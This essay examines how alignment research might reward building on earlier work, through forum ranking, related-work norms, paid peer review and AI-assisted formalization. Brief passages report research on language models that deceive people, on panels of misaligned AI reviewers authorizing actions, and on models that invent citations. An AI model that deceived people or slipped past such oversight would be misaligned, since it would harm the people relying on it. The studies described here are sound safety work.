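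Shah did see value in a detailed review by someone competent. It would help him judge how much a result should change his mind by pointing out where the evidence was weaker than it looked. An organiser suspected that reviews like this were most useful soon after publication, and that a two-year delay suited judgements about importance. If so, the Annual Review comes too late for people who want to extend a post, because they need to know about the post's mistakes before they start.

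### Ranking posts by reviews and links

The commenter who made the most ambitious proposal in that discussion thought LessWrong probably worked worse than academic publishing for AI safety research. People stop reading most posts within days, while academic papers collect citations over months or years. The commenter considered citations a far better guide to usefulness.

Under this design, the Alignment Forum would automatically show every post that its author had labelled as research. Readers could comment as usual or write a structured review with required sections and a rating. Posts would be ranked by their reviewers' ratings, perhaps adjusted for the reviewers' reputations, and by how many other posts linked to them, with no weight given to upvotes. The commenter accepted that posts would reach the front page slowly, since busy researchers would rarely review anything within a week,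 but said the posts would also stay there longer.

Suppose each favourable review is worth three points and each link from the past six months is worth one. Somebody posts a careful test of a three-year-old idea. The post starts with no points, so it doesn't appear on the front page, where the karma system would have given it a few days of attention. Two weeks later, a favourable review gives it three points. If three people link to it over the next few months, it has six points and is still visible after the most popular posts from around the same time have disappeared.

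The old post scores higher than the new test of it. If eight recent posts link to the old post, it has eight points, and the test adds a ninth even if it refutes the post, because a simple count includes critical links as well as favorable ones. Whoever ran the test gains nothing until somebody links to it.

The ranking would therefore reward authors whose work other people build on, not the people who build on it. An ambitious author's best strategy might be to write a new framework that everyone else has to cite. To reward extension, the Forum would also need to send readers from earlier posts to the work that builds on them, perhaps by listing each test prominently on the page of the post it tests.

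A new framework by an unknown author would fare worst, because it has no ready audience and would struggle to find one without a place on the front page. A test of a well-known idea at least has an audience among people who already use that idea, and some of them may review it or link to it. Early authors would have an advantage because their posts have had years to collect links. Counting only recent links would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because visible posts get more readers, some of whom will link to them in their own posts. A small group could also promote its own work by linking to one another's posts.

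Nobody appears to have built this system. One of the Forum's maintainers admitted neglecting its design for some time and welcomed concrete ideas, but had different criticisms of it. Another participant had helped with an attempt to make similar changes to OpenReview, a peer review website, and said the project had become too complex for the engineering time available. That participant preferred to start a journal with paid reviewers. LessWrong has some of the parts, including a button for writing reviews and a record of which posts link to which, but it uses the reviews once a year and still ranks its front page by karma and age.

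The Forum could test the idea with little effort by adding a second list of posts, sorted by recent links and reviews, beside the front page. New posts would still get their first few days of attention. The Forum could also count how often readers opened old posts from the second list and how many of those readers went on to write about them, which would provide the follow-up data that the Annual Review has never collected.

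## Would required related-work sections and peer review make authors build on earlier work?

A ranking based on links works only if people make the links. A related-work rule would require authors to make them by naming the earlier work their post or paper most resembles and explaining how theirs differs.

Academics already have a norm like this. According to the Overcoming Bias post *Situate Your Essay*, they expect a paper to cite the closest earlier work on its topic as well as the sources that influenced it. The author should have read that earlier work, explain fairly how the new paper relates to it, and answer any points in it that bear on the paper's thesis. Public intellectuals have a looser habit of mentioning other prominent people who have discussed the topic lately. An author who cites only real influences can be honest and still repeat something published ten years ago.

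### Who proposed it for the forums

In late 2022, when most posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had no related-work section, a LessWrong contributor drafted an argument for including them. The contributor wanted a stronger norm, which is milder than a rule because readers would enforce it by complaining. By the time the post was published, as *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections*, its author had become less keen on campaigning for the idea. The author still thinks missing citations do harm, because several people spend time deriving the same result and posts are less clear about what they contribute.

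Neither forum seems to have adopted a rule of this kind or tried one out, so there are no results to report.

A related-work section can make a proposal clearer. If a post proposes that an AI system should have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, a reader who knows Thornley's work will wonder whether this is the same proposal. Two sentences of comparison would answer that and tell other readers that Thornley's work exists. Without them, every interested reader has to make the comparison separately. A required comparison might also have alerted the judges of the AI Alignment Awards to Yoav Shoham's earlier papers on one winner's idea.

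But comparing a post with earlier work doesn't make it an extension of that work. An author who finds a similar earlier idea can drop the post, rewrite it to test or improve that idea, or publish it almost unchanged with a sentence on how it differs. People who complain about a lack of continuity want the rewrite, but adding a sentence is far less work. If Soares is right that researchers follow their own intuitions, few authors will give up a framing that feels natural to them just because someone else published a different one first. The rule would probably do more to show readers that two lines of work are related than to change what authors work on.

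### What it would cost authors

In one LessWrong exchange, a user suggested that people who write up an idea without first asking a language model about earlier work may be wasting their time. Another disliked this advice because of past experience. When they used to research topics thoroughly before giving their own view, they often got tired and lost interest before writing anything, so nobody could learn whether the idea was new, correct their misconceptions or find out that they cared about the subject. They also feared that the reading had overwritten subtle parts of their original view without their noticing.

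The first user accepted the tradeoff but doubted that it looks good to have thought about something without checking what others think. The complaint is one person's experience, and it would be hard to measure how common it is because posts that people never finish because of a rule can't be counted.

Both users agreed that ordinary searches usually fail because authors use completely different words for essentially the same idea. Language models are better at this. The editors of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, plan to use them to find reviewers, partly because the models can translate concepts from one field to another. According to the journal's April 2026 post on AI tools, a bad suggestion does little harm because an editor can simply dismiss it. An author could search for earlier work in the same way and get a list in minutes, but reading the listed work would still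 take hours or days.

Requiring a related-work section would burden outsiders most. A decision theorist who wants to post about shutdown knows the decision theory literature but not 17 years of LessWrong posts, while a regular reader picked up many of those references without trying. Forum regulars have gaps in the academic literature, as the Shoham case shows. A moderator enforcing the rule would have to decide which gaps matter, and might well notice only a missing forum post.

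The rule would also need to limit how much earlier work a paper must discuss. One commenter compared some demands for citations to asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite research on mice. Psychologists should know that research on mice exists, but not every paper needs a paragraph about it. The commenter thought that a paper on interpreting deep neural networks could likewise skip the literature on interpreting decision trees, or the theory of formal languages, unless it used ideas from them. Requiring papers to discuss only the closest earlier work, rather than survey the literature, would avoid most of this padding.

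Academics also have a practical problem citing forum posts. *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum* said there was no easy way to do it in an academic paper. A commenter explained the tags they had added to their personal website so that Google Scholar, the search engine that counts academic citations, would recognise its pages. If Scholar doesn't count a citation, a forum author gets less credit when academics build on their work. Fixing this would be easier than changing authors' habits.

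### Sections that nobody checks

Informal pressure already has some effect. When one LessWrong author wrote a prior-work section, they had in mind another user's complaint that posts often lacked a clear one. A critic who saw only two references then faulted the post for not citing at least ten papers. It cited 14, but ambiguous formatting had hidden the rest. The author thought the section clearly contrasted the work with what came before, but the critic had first looked at the number of references. An author who expects readers to count references has a reason to add more, even if they don't help anyone understand the post.

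Language models have made it easier to fill a related-work section without reading anything. They can write a plausible paragraph in seconds, and may cite papers that don't exist. The Alignment Journal's editors found many tools that check whether each reference is a real paper, which they describe as a basic defence against fraudulent and hallucinated citations. Some publishers run other checks. Springer Nature checks for irrelevant references, and Frontiers flags suspicious references, plagiarism and manipulated images. Frontiers' checks help it filter out about 35% of submissions before an editor sees them.

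A forum could run the same basic check on every post, but it would catch only the most obvious empty compliance. Robust tools for checking that a cited paper supports the claim beside it were only starting to appear in spring 2026, and it's harder still to judge whether an author has picked the right earlier work and described the difference fairly. The AAAI-26 conference gave an AI-written review to each of 22,977 submissions. Across 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The AI reviewers were good at finding technical errors but weak at judging novelty and significance, the skill a related-work rule depends on. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a new trial might go better.

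A gentler design would have the software privately suggest earlier work to authors before they publish. The ICLR 2025 conference tried something similar with reviewers. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and sent the reviewers optional comments, for example when the paper had already answered a criticism. About 27% of those who got comments revised their reviews, and blinded judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Authors may respond differently, since a comment about earlier work might mean that their main idea is not new. Still, the forums could copy the experiment at little cost, and authors could ignore the suggestions and publish anyway.

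### Karma for finding forerunners

The user who regretted doing so much reading suggested letting authors post whatever they liked and rewarding other people for linking posts to earlier work. Anyone could propose a link between a post and an earlier one with the same idea, and would earn karma if readers found the link useful. The user wanted many people to build bots that suggest links, alongside others who do it by hand. The site would supply only the rewards and perhaps a built-in version of the best links.

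Suppose a newcomer posts an idea that closely resembles Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, and a bot suggests a link between them within minutes. Somebody who follows the topic gets a notification, reads the new post and decides whether the link is right. If it is, the newcomer learns where the idea is already being discussed. If it isn't, the reader votes against the link, which weakens it and gives the bot's makers training data. If the post adds something new, the reader can restate that part as a separate idea branching off from Garrabrant's.

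A redundant post would still have some use under this scheme, because the site could attach it to the original idea without cluttering the front page, and readers could see how many people had arrived at that idea independently.

Another user liked the plan but said it had to be mostly automatic, because people who know a subject deeply have little time to read, let alone organise other people's reading. LessWrong already has topic tags, but nobody seems to have built the reward.

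If each link earned karma, bots could flood the site with obvious ones, so votes against bad links would be very important. The scheme would also reward people for spotting a resemblance rather than for doing something with it. But unlike a required section, it would take none of the author's time before publication and could not stop a newcomer from posting. The worst likely outcome is that the site collects bad links that readers ignore.

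### Peer review at ILIAD

With peer review, a reviewer who knows the field can name an earlier paper that the author missed, and an editor can withhold acceptance until the author has dealt with it. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, counted forcing comparison with the existing literature among the main benefits of a good journal. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) describes their attempt to provide that for alignment research.

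About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in 2024, and nine of its papers made up the first issue of the proceedings. The organisers had worried most about getting enough submissions, but they got enough and thought the overall quality was good. The reviewing went less well. Each author was given two other submissions at random to review, often outside their expertise. Reviewers from outside a field can judge whether an argument is clear but are unlikely to know whether someone has made it before. The editors also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. The issue took more than eight months, which they called silly, and they set a target of two months for the next one.

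Reviewers for the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, could earn $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether it was positive or negative. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment that appears beside the author's own abstract. With an average of two and a half reviews at about $300 each, plus $100 for the abstract, the cost came to about $850 per paper.

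The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies after the conference. The organisers could not tell whether the offer of payment or the conference deadline had made the first reports prompt. By April 2026 they had not yet paid the reviewers or surveyed them about the scheme.

### What a reviewer abstract adds

The instructions asked reviewers to write 150 to 500 words on a paper's caveats, strengths, weaknesses, implications and relationship to earlier work, as appropriate. Reviewers were asked to describe specific faults instead of calling a paper weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. The Alignment Journal's April 2026 plans include three of the resulting texts.

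One paper showed when a very wide neural network with random settings produces nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random function would. The abstract presented the result, but an anonymous reviewer explained how much of it others had already done. Earlier theory had shown that the values at each layer of such a network follow a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, so the authors only had to find when those values are uncorrelated. This happens if the function applied at each unit averages zero. The reviewer called the work "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still thought it useful. The reviewer also noted that the paper adapted an earlier conjecture about reversible circuits to neural networks.

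An author has an obvious reason not to write that sentence. A reviewer has less reason to avoid it, and readers are more likely to believe that a small extension is useful when a reviewer says so than when its author does.

In another paper, Abram Demski asked when an agent that uses updateless decision theory would trust itself and not want to change its own design. Such an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it made any observations. Demski started from a criterion by Yudkowsky and a theory by Wei Dai, tried to improve on earlier proofs that needed strong assumptions, and borrowed tools from Andrew Critch and from Garrabrant's Finite Factored Sets. This is the kind of stacking that researchers complain is missing from alignment work. Demski was already a central figure in that line of work, though, so the prospect of review probably had little to do with it.

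The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned readers that the new theorems needed strong assumptions and that the proofs might disappoint anyone hoping for surprising mathematics. He also wrote that the paper's way of counting copies of an agent suited updateless theories better than theories in which an agent simply updates on what it sees. Somebody who wanted to extend Demski's paper could start from these weaknesses, which they would have to find again themselves if the review had given only a one-word decision.

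Authors can ask for changes to a reviewer abstract and withdraw the paper if they don't get them, which gives them some power to soften an unwelcome comparison. The ILIAD organisers had expected conflict over this but found very little. Reviewers, on the other hand, might overstate a paper's debt to their own work.

### What the Alignment Journal will accept

The Alignment Journal is the same group's larger attempt. Managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run it with eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy. The senior editors decide which papers to accept. Paul Christiano is on the advisory board. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a donor fund, paid for the first year.

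The April plans set out a possible payment scheme of $100 per review plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished in three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one finished in two weeks, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders thought $3,000 per paper was reasonable, since a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000. Researchers can nominate themselves to review any paper that passes the first screening, which should help avoid the mismatches of the first ILIAD issue.

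The Alignment Journal published its acceptance criteria in September 2026. A paper must be correct and improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It does not have to be strictly novel. The editors will accept work that synthesises ideas or translates them between fields if it meets the other standards.

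They also want more negative results, such as counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalize an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. This covers some of the most useful follow-up work on natural abstractions. Harwood and Gillen's counterexamples to Wentworth and Lorell's proof would fit, and their failed attempts to repair it might too. When Wentworth found in 2021 that chaos had ruined his plan, he could explain why, and a journal like this would have given him somewhere to publish the explanation. The criteria also favour authors who make their work easy to build on, and the reviewer abstract is supposed to warn readers if authors haven't shared the code or data that other researchers would need.

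These rules could change what people write, because a careful refutation would count as a publication that the author could list on a job application. But the editors will reject without review any agenda or position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and any survey that lacks deep synthesis. When a reader of the first announcement asked about replications of experiments, one of the founders answered that they were not planning to support them yet, because they wanted a tight, theoretical scope for the launch. Under the September criteria, the editors welcome experiments that support or challenge a general claim, so a replication that did so might be accepted, though an exact repeat probably would not.

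The journal also rejects minor variations, but only when authors are expanding a paper of their own that a conference or workshop has already published. Adding proofs left out of the conference version or a slightly different experiment isn't enough. A modest extension of someone else's result has to pass the ordinary test of whether it is worth reading now.

The ILIAD editors were less encouraging in 2025, when they listed "incremental" papers, along with deceptive and boring ones, among those that nobody should write. They softened this in the comments, saying they cared whether a few researchers would find a paper much more useful than existing work. They then accepted the neural network paper that its reviewer called a straightforward extension. But a researcher deciding whether to spend three months checking someone else's theorem may see only the original criticism of "incremental"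 papers.

### The first submissions

The founders of *The Alignment Journal* had hoped to take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest. In September they invited selected authors to submit, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could. Its home page that day listed four papers under review and none published. The editors now call the reviewer abstract a review summary.

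| Paper under review | What it does with earlier work | Reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| "General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity" | Extends an earlier theorem | 1 of 2 |
| "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" | Builds a mathematical model of a familiar worry | 0 of 2 |
| "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review" | Reviews the limitations of more than 20 proposed methods | 2 of 3 |
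| "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents" | Introduces a new safety condition for panels of AI reviewers | 0 of 2 |

The world-models paper is the clearest extension. The earlier theorem showed that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals almost as well as possible, anyone who asks it enough questions can roughly reconstruct its environment, so the agent must contain a model of that environment. The proof assumed that the agent never acts randomly and can see everything around it. The new paper drops both assumptions and shows that the result also holds for less general agents.

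The fragility paper examines the fear that a powerful system will cause a catastrophe if it pursues a goal that only approximates human values. It works out how accurate the approximation has to be, under several definitions of accuracy, and concludes that designers should limit how hard a system optimises and not rely only on training before deployment.

The paper on panels is closer to a new framework. Suppose several AI reviewers, none of which shares your goals, vote on whether to allow an action. Each one approves if the action serves its own goals at least as well as some safe default would. If all of them approve, the action also serves any weighted mix of their goals, with no negative weights, at least as well as the default. The panel therefore protects you as long as your goals can be written as such a mix. For the panel to tolerate a fixed number of votes against, your goals must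 still be such a mix after you remove any group of reviewers of that size. The paper calls this property "coalitional alignment".

Three of the four submissions therefore start from earlier ideas. This is an encouraging but weak sign, because the journal requires authors to post a preprint first. The papers existed before its reviewers read them, so they show what kind of author the journal attracts. To learn whether review makes authors build on earlier work, the editors could check each accepted version against its preprint and count the comparisons with earlier work that reviewers added. This would take little extra effort, since the preprints are public and the editors have promised to publish data about their process.

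### Speculative work

The journal displaces a modest amount of research. The Long-Term Future Fund estimates that a year of a researcher's time costs about $100,000, so the $3,000 in reviewer payments for one paper would fund about a week and a half of work. Payments for fifty papers a year would fund one and a half researchers. The reviewers' time matters more, because the people best able to review a hard theoretical paper are often those best able to write one. The founders think researchers should spend between none and a quarter of their working hours reviewing, and that full-time reviewers would be a bad idea.

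The larger risk is that reviewers may struggle to judge new frameworks. In the debate on *Review AI Alignment posts*, Shah said that academic reviewers spend little effort on whether a paper's problem is important and mostly confirm that academia already considers it so. A new framework often proposes a new problem, so a reviewer with that habit has nothing to compare it with.

A researcher raised the same worry when the founders announced the journal. They thought most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, in areas that still lack basic concepts. They asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that made some progress on what matters, even if the ideas weren't settled or clear in the author's own mind.

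One of the founders replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. He also said it was dangerous for a new technical journal to publish in areas with less objective standards, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it at the start. He agreed it was pointless to found a journal that excluded the work that matters, and suggested that someone compile a list of model papers to make the case for philosophy. The researcher proposed Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory for the list, but conceded that some of the work they most wanted to protect probably couldn't go in a journal.

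Under its September criteria, the journal welcomes decision theory, moral philosophy, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Thornley's theorems would easily meet that standard, but many frameworks would not have met it when they first appeared. For example, the journal might have published Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem on natural latents, but probably not the loose hypothesis that led to it.

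This does little harm while the forums stay open, because authors can still post early ideas there and submit a paper once the ideas are precise. It would do more harm if publication became the usual sign of serious work. The founders want the journal to help funders recognise the best alignment research, and in their first announcement they listed becoming a "status-chasing bottleneck" among the ways the project could fail. A grantmaker who expected publications would favour researchers whose ideas are already precise.

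A compulsory related-work section on the forums would affect speculative writers more directly, since most of them have nowhere else to publish. The forums could limit the damage by requiring the section only on posts that authors label as finished research, but authors could then avoid writing one by leaving off the label.

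## How many new ideas would the field give up in exchange?

All of these redesigns would move some money, time or attention from new lines of work to old ones. That is a bad trade if the new lines would be better, and there are serious arguments that they would be.

Nate Soares included a toy model with his complaint that researchers don't stack. In it, every research leader's approach would eventually work, but each needs 30 years of study that a bigger team can't shorten. The field then finishes 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join, so a funder who delays that first approach by five years delays the solution by five years. Soares added that real approaches would take different lengths of time, so extra starts help a little. For example, if the lengths were spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, then on average one approach would take 30 years, the shortest of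 three would take 25, and the shortest of nine would take 22.

The toy model also gives a reason to help existing leaders. Soares thought good support might double a leader's speed, which would cut a 30-year path to 15 years. In the example above, no number of new starts brings the time below 20 years. But the toy model assumes that the chosen path leads to a solution, and a funder can count on the time saved only if it does.

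Soares also suspected that the first generation of researchers may be unable to see the workable approaches, because the necessary intuitions come from growing up with the partial successes and failures of earlier approaches. If so, the field needs some people to try approaches early and others to find out how those attempts failed.

### The case for many mistakes

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) defends exploration. Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but thought the field was making progress, because most scientific advances begin as ideas that are partly wrong. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's, and chemists worked out the formulas of basic molecules by combining several incomplete approaches. Any one line of work also tends to yield less new evidence the longer people pursue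 it. Shimi therefore disliked the popular question of which alignment researcher you would want ten copies of, since ten different researchers would find more.

Shimi reviewed seven agendas, including Wentworth's work on abstraction and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, and gave a doubt and a benefit for each. He expected many of them to change direction or end, but still wanted more work on them.

This also partly supports extension, because a mistake is productive only if somebody corrects it. One of Shimi's examples is Einstein, who was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at seeing what the known facts of physics implied. Stronger mathematicians then derived much more from his theory.

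### What two programmes for new ideas produced

Shimi put the argument into practice with Refine, a program meant to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it, and Conjecture, the company where Shimi worked, hosted it from August to October 2022. Five participants studied the history and philosophy of science and the core ideas of alignment for two weeks, then spent ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback on them and writing them up. Shimi mentored them as a generalist, so that they would not simply adopt a specialist's agenda.

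In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

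Shimi blamed some of this on recruitment. Refine advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so it drew similar people and had little chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it left them to work out what would solve alignment, and Shimi preferred to work on that question directly. No second cohort was planned, partly because MATS was already training conceptual researchers.

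Zero out of five is weak evidence about how often new ideas succeed. If each participant had a 10% chance of finding a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time, and at 30% each, about one time in six. Someone who had discussed the programme with Shimi agreed that three months was too short, and thought the standard was harsh because variations on existing approaches are the most common kind of success even when the organisers do everything right.

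AE Studio, a software consultancy, set up a team to pursue neglected approaches to alignment. It reasoned that if there are 100 such approaches and each has a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99%.

That calculation treats the approaches as independent, as AE Studio acknowledged. If many of them share an assumption, such as that lessons from human brains carry over to AI systems, one error could make them all fail. The calculation also applies equally to 100 neglected old ideas. Because it leaves out costs, a funder can't use it to choose between new and old ideas.

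Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time researchers work on the programme, and lists three papers. In one, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models to represent themselves and other people more similarly. They ran each model on a sentence about itself and a matching sentence about someone else, then adjusted it so that its internal activity differed less between the two. They also measured how often it deceived people in a scenario adapted from earlier research. Training three models, five times each, took about 65 minutes.

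AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* also lists a paper on neural networks that learn to predict their own internal states. There seems to be no public list of the approaches AE Studio tried and dropped, so its record doesn't give a success rate either.

### What would 100 researcher-years buy?

This model is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Starting an idea, which means working on it until somebody could test it, takes *s* researcher-years. Testing it takes *t*, and developing a good idea into something useful takes *d*. A new idea is good with probability *p*, and an untested old one with probability *q*. In this first version, the test is always right.

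A funder who starts from scratch must pay for 1/p new ideas, on average, to find a good one. A funder who works through the backlog pays for 1/q tests, because somebody has already paid to start those ideas. On average, one developed good idea costs:

- **From scratch:** (s + t)/p + d
- **From the backlog:** t/q + d

The backlog is therefore cheaper when q is greater than pt/(s + t).

Suppose that starting a new idea takes one researcher-year, testing it takes another, developing it takes five, and one new idea in ten is good. Getting one developed idea from scratch then takes 25 researcher-years, 20 to start and test ten ideas and five to develop the good one. With 100 researcher-years, which would cost about $10 million at the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate, the field would start 40 new ideas and develop four.

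| Source of ideas | Chance that an idea is good | Researcher-years per developed idea | Developed ideas | Ideas tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 25 | 4 | 40 |
| Backlog | 10% | 15 | 6.7 | 67 |
| Backlog | 5% | 25 | 4 | 80 |
| Backlog | 2% | 55 | 1.8 | 91 |

If old ideas are as good as new ones, a funder who switched entirely to the backlog would give up 40 new ideas and gain 2.7 developed ones. The switch breaks even if an old idea has a 5% chance of being good. More generally, at these costs, an old idea needs to be at least half as likely to be good as a new one. Researchers who disagree widely about how hard alignment is might still agree on that ratio.

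The field probably doesn't have 67 old ideas worth testing. Suppose it has 20, and one in ten is good. Testing them all takes 20 years and finds two good ones. Developing both takes another ten years. The remaining 70 years are enough to develop 2.8 ideas from scratch, for a total of 4.8 developed ideas. The field starts 28 new ideas instead of 40, so it gives up twelve, about one of which would have been good, and gets two good old ones in return.

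It's hard to guess how good the backlog is. Readers may have found flaws in neglected ideas and moved on without writing anything, in which case old ideas are worse than they look. But some ideas, like the ones in ALTER's contest, are neglected because few people can work on them.

The time it takes to understand someone else's work also matters. If a researcher needs a second year to learn an unfamiliar framework before testing it, the break-even point rises from 5% to 10%, and the backlog no longer has any advantage over equally good new ideas. An author testing their own idea doesn't need that extra year but has less reason to look for flaws.

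Suppose a test also passes one bad idea in ten, and nobody notices the error until the idea has had five years of development. The break-even point becomes p(t + df)/(s + t + df), where *f* is the share of bad ideas that pass. With *f* at 10%, it rises from 5% to 6%, because a funder working through worse ideas will develop more bad ideas for each success.

Some researchers, like the Howard Hughes biologists, may have new ideas that are far better than average. If Soares is right about intuitions, a funder who moved them to testing old ideas might lose their new ones and get only mediocre tests.

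New lines of work also contribute to each other and to older ones, as Finite Factored Sets did to Demski's paper on agents that trust themselves. The model omits these contributions and any use later researchers might make of a failed idea, so it somewhat undervalues both new starts and careful tests.

### How should researchers divide up the work?

The model puts the whole budget into whichever source is cheaper. Philosophers of science have mostly recommended something less extreme. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community often does better if some of its members work on a method that looks worse, because each extra person on a line of work usually adds less than the last.

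Suppose an established line of work has a 62% chance of success with three researchers and 65% with four, and a new line has a 15% chance with one. If the fourth researcher joins the established line, the field's chance of success is 65%. If that researcher tries the new line instead, the chance that at least one line succeeds is about 68%, assuming the two are independent.

Kitcher also noticed that scientists who all follow the evidence might all choose the method that looks best. Ambition can spread them across more methods, because someone working on a neglected method has fewer rivals for the credit. An alignment researcher who wants a framework of their own may therefore be helping the field, even if the motive is vanity.

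In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so the custom gives scientists roughly the right incentives when they choose between competing programmes. But this works only if people can recognise the discovery. That's easy with a proof of a stated conjecture, like the one Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for, and much harder with a framework, where credit may go to whoever named the concepts instead of whoever showed that they work.

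In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods and learn from one another's results. When everyone saw every result, a run of bad luck could lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Communities that shared less information were slower but more often right, and so were communities of stubborn scientists. Combining limited sharing with stubbornness worked badly because the scientists could disagree for far too long.

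Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found in simulations that limited communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, mostly when the evidence is scarce and noisy. Conceptual alignment research looks like one. A funder who pays for one test of an old idea and publicises the result could accidentally end a good line of work, so a negative result on an important idea might justify paying someone else to test it again.

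Some experimental evidence comes from AI systems that do research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studied how a weak model can train a stronger one and shared their findings on a forum. They made much less progress when they all began from the same place, because they quickly settled on similar ideas. Giving each copy a slightly different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot.

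Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, got a different result with a newer model. Their systems did no better when they explored a wider range of ideas, and giving five systems different human ideas to start from didn't help. Removing the shared forum seemed to hurt, though they tested that only once. Both experiments used problems where a computer could score every attempt, so a bad early result was less likely to mislead anyone.

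### Which costs are AI tools reducing?

AI tools can make it cheaper to start ideas, to test them, or both. With the same assumptions as before, and old ideas as good as new ones, 100 researcher-years would buy:

| Cost of starting (years) | Cost of testing (years) | Break-even chance for old ideas | Developed from scratch | Developed from the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 4 | 6.7 |
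| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 14.3 | 16.7 |

If only testing gets cheaper, almost any old idea that isn't hopeless is worth checking. If starting gets cheaper too, the break-even point returns to 5%, and the choice matters less because most of the money goes to development either way.

Checking mathematics has become much cheaper. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that in 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £934,000 to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and that even this project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a proof in 11 days. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he formalized his own 145-page paper in about 36 hours, using AI subscriptions that cost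 $200 a month each.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the AI safety startup Resolution formalized a major theorem in geometry in about a week, for an estimated $135,000. Resolution then used the result to extend earlier work in singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible settings affects what it learns.

Alignment theories may take more work to formalize than their length suggests. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from advanced mathematics. Their success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing definitions and intermediate results. A young theory like infra-Bayesianism has many of its own definitions, so the first person to formalize part of it would have to build a lot that later users could reuse.

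A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Lean accepts it as a statement, although it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but can't detect a misstatement that happens to be true. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its recent theorems, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result.

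Ambiguity matters most when people test someone else's idea. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, because only the author knows the intended meaning. A stranger formalizing a forum post about corrigibility would have to guess or write to its author. In the model, proving the wrong statement counts as a bad idea passing its test. If that happens to one bad idea in ten, cheap testing lowers the break-even point to about 4% instead of 0.9%.

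A proof doesn't help much if nobody can use it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was formalizing a result about packing spheres when a company published its own AI-written version. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than starting again, so they discarded it, though they still used AI to write the replacement. A grant to formalize an old alignment result should probably pay for code that the next researcher can read.

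Experiments have become cheaper too, when there is a benchmark to aim for. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while their human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The AI systems produced 1,601 methods meant to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. People with at least a year's experience in AI safety had submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the AI systems, because only they could keep improving their methods.

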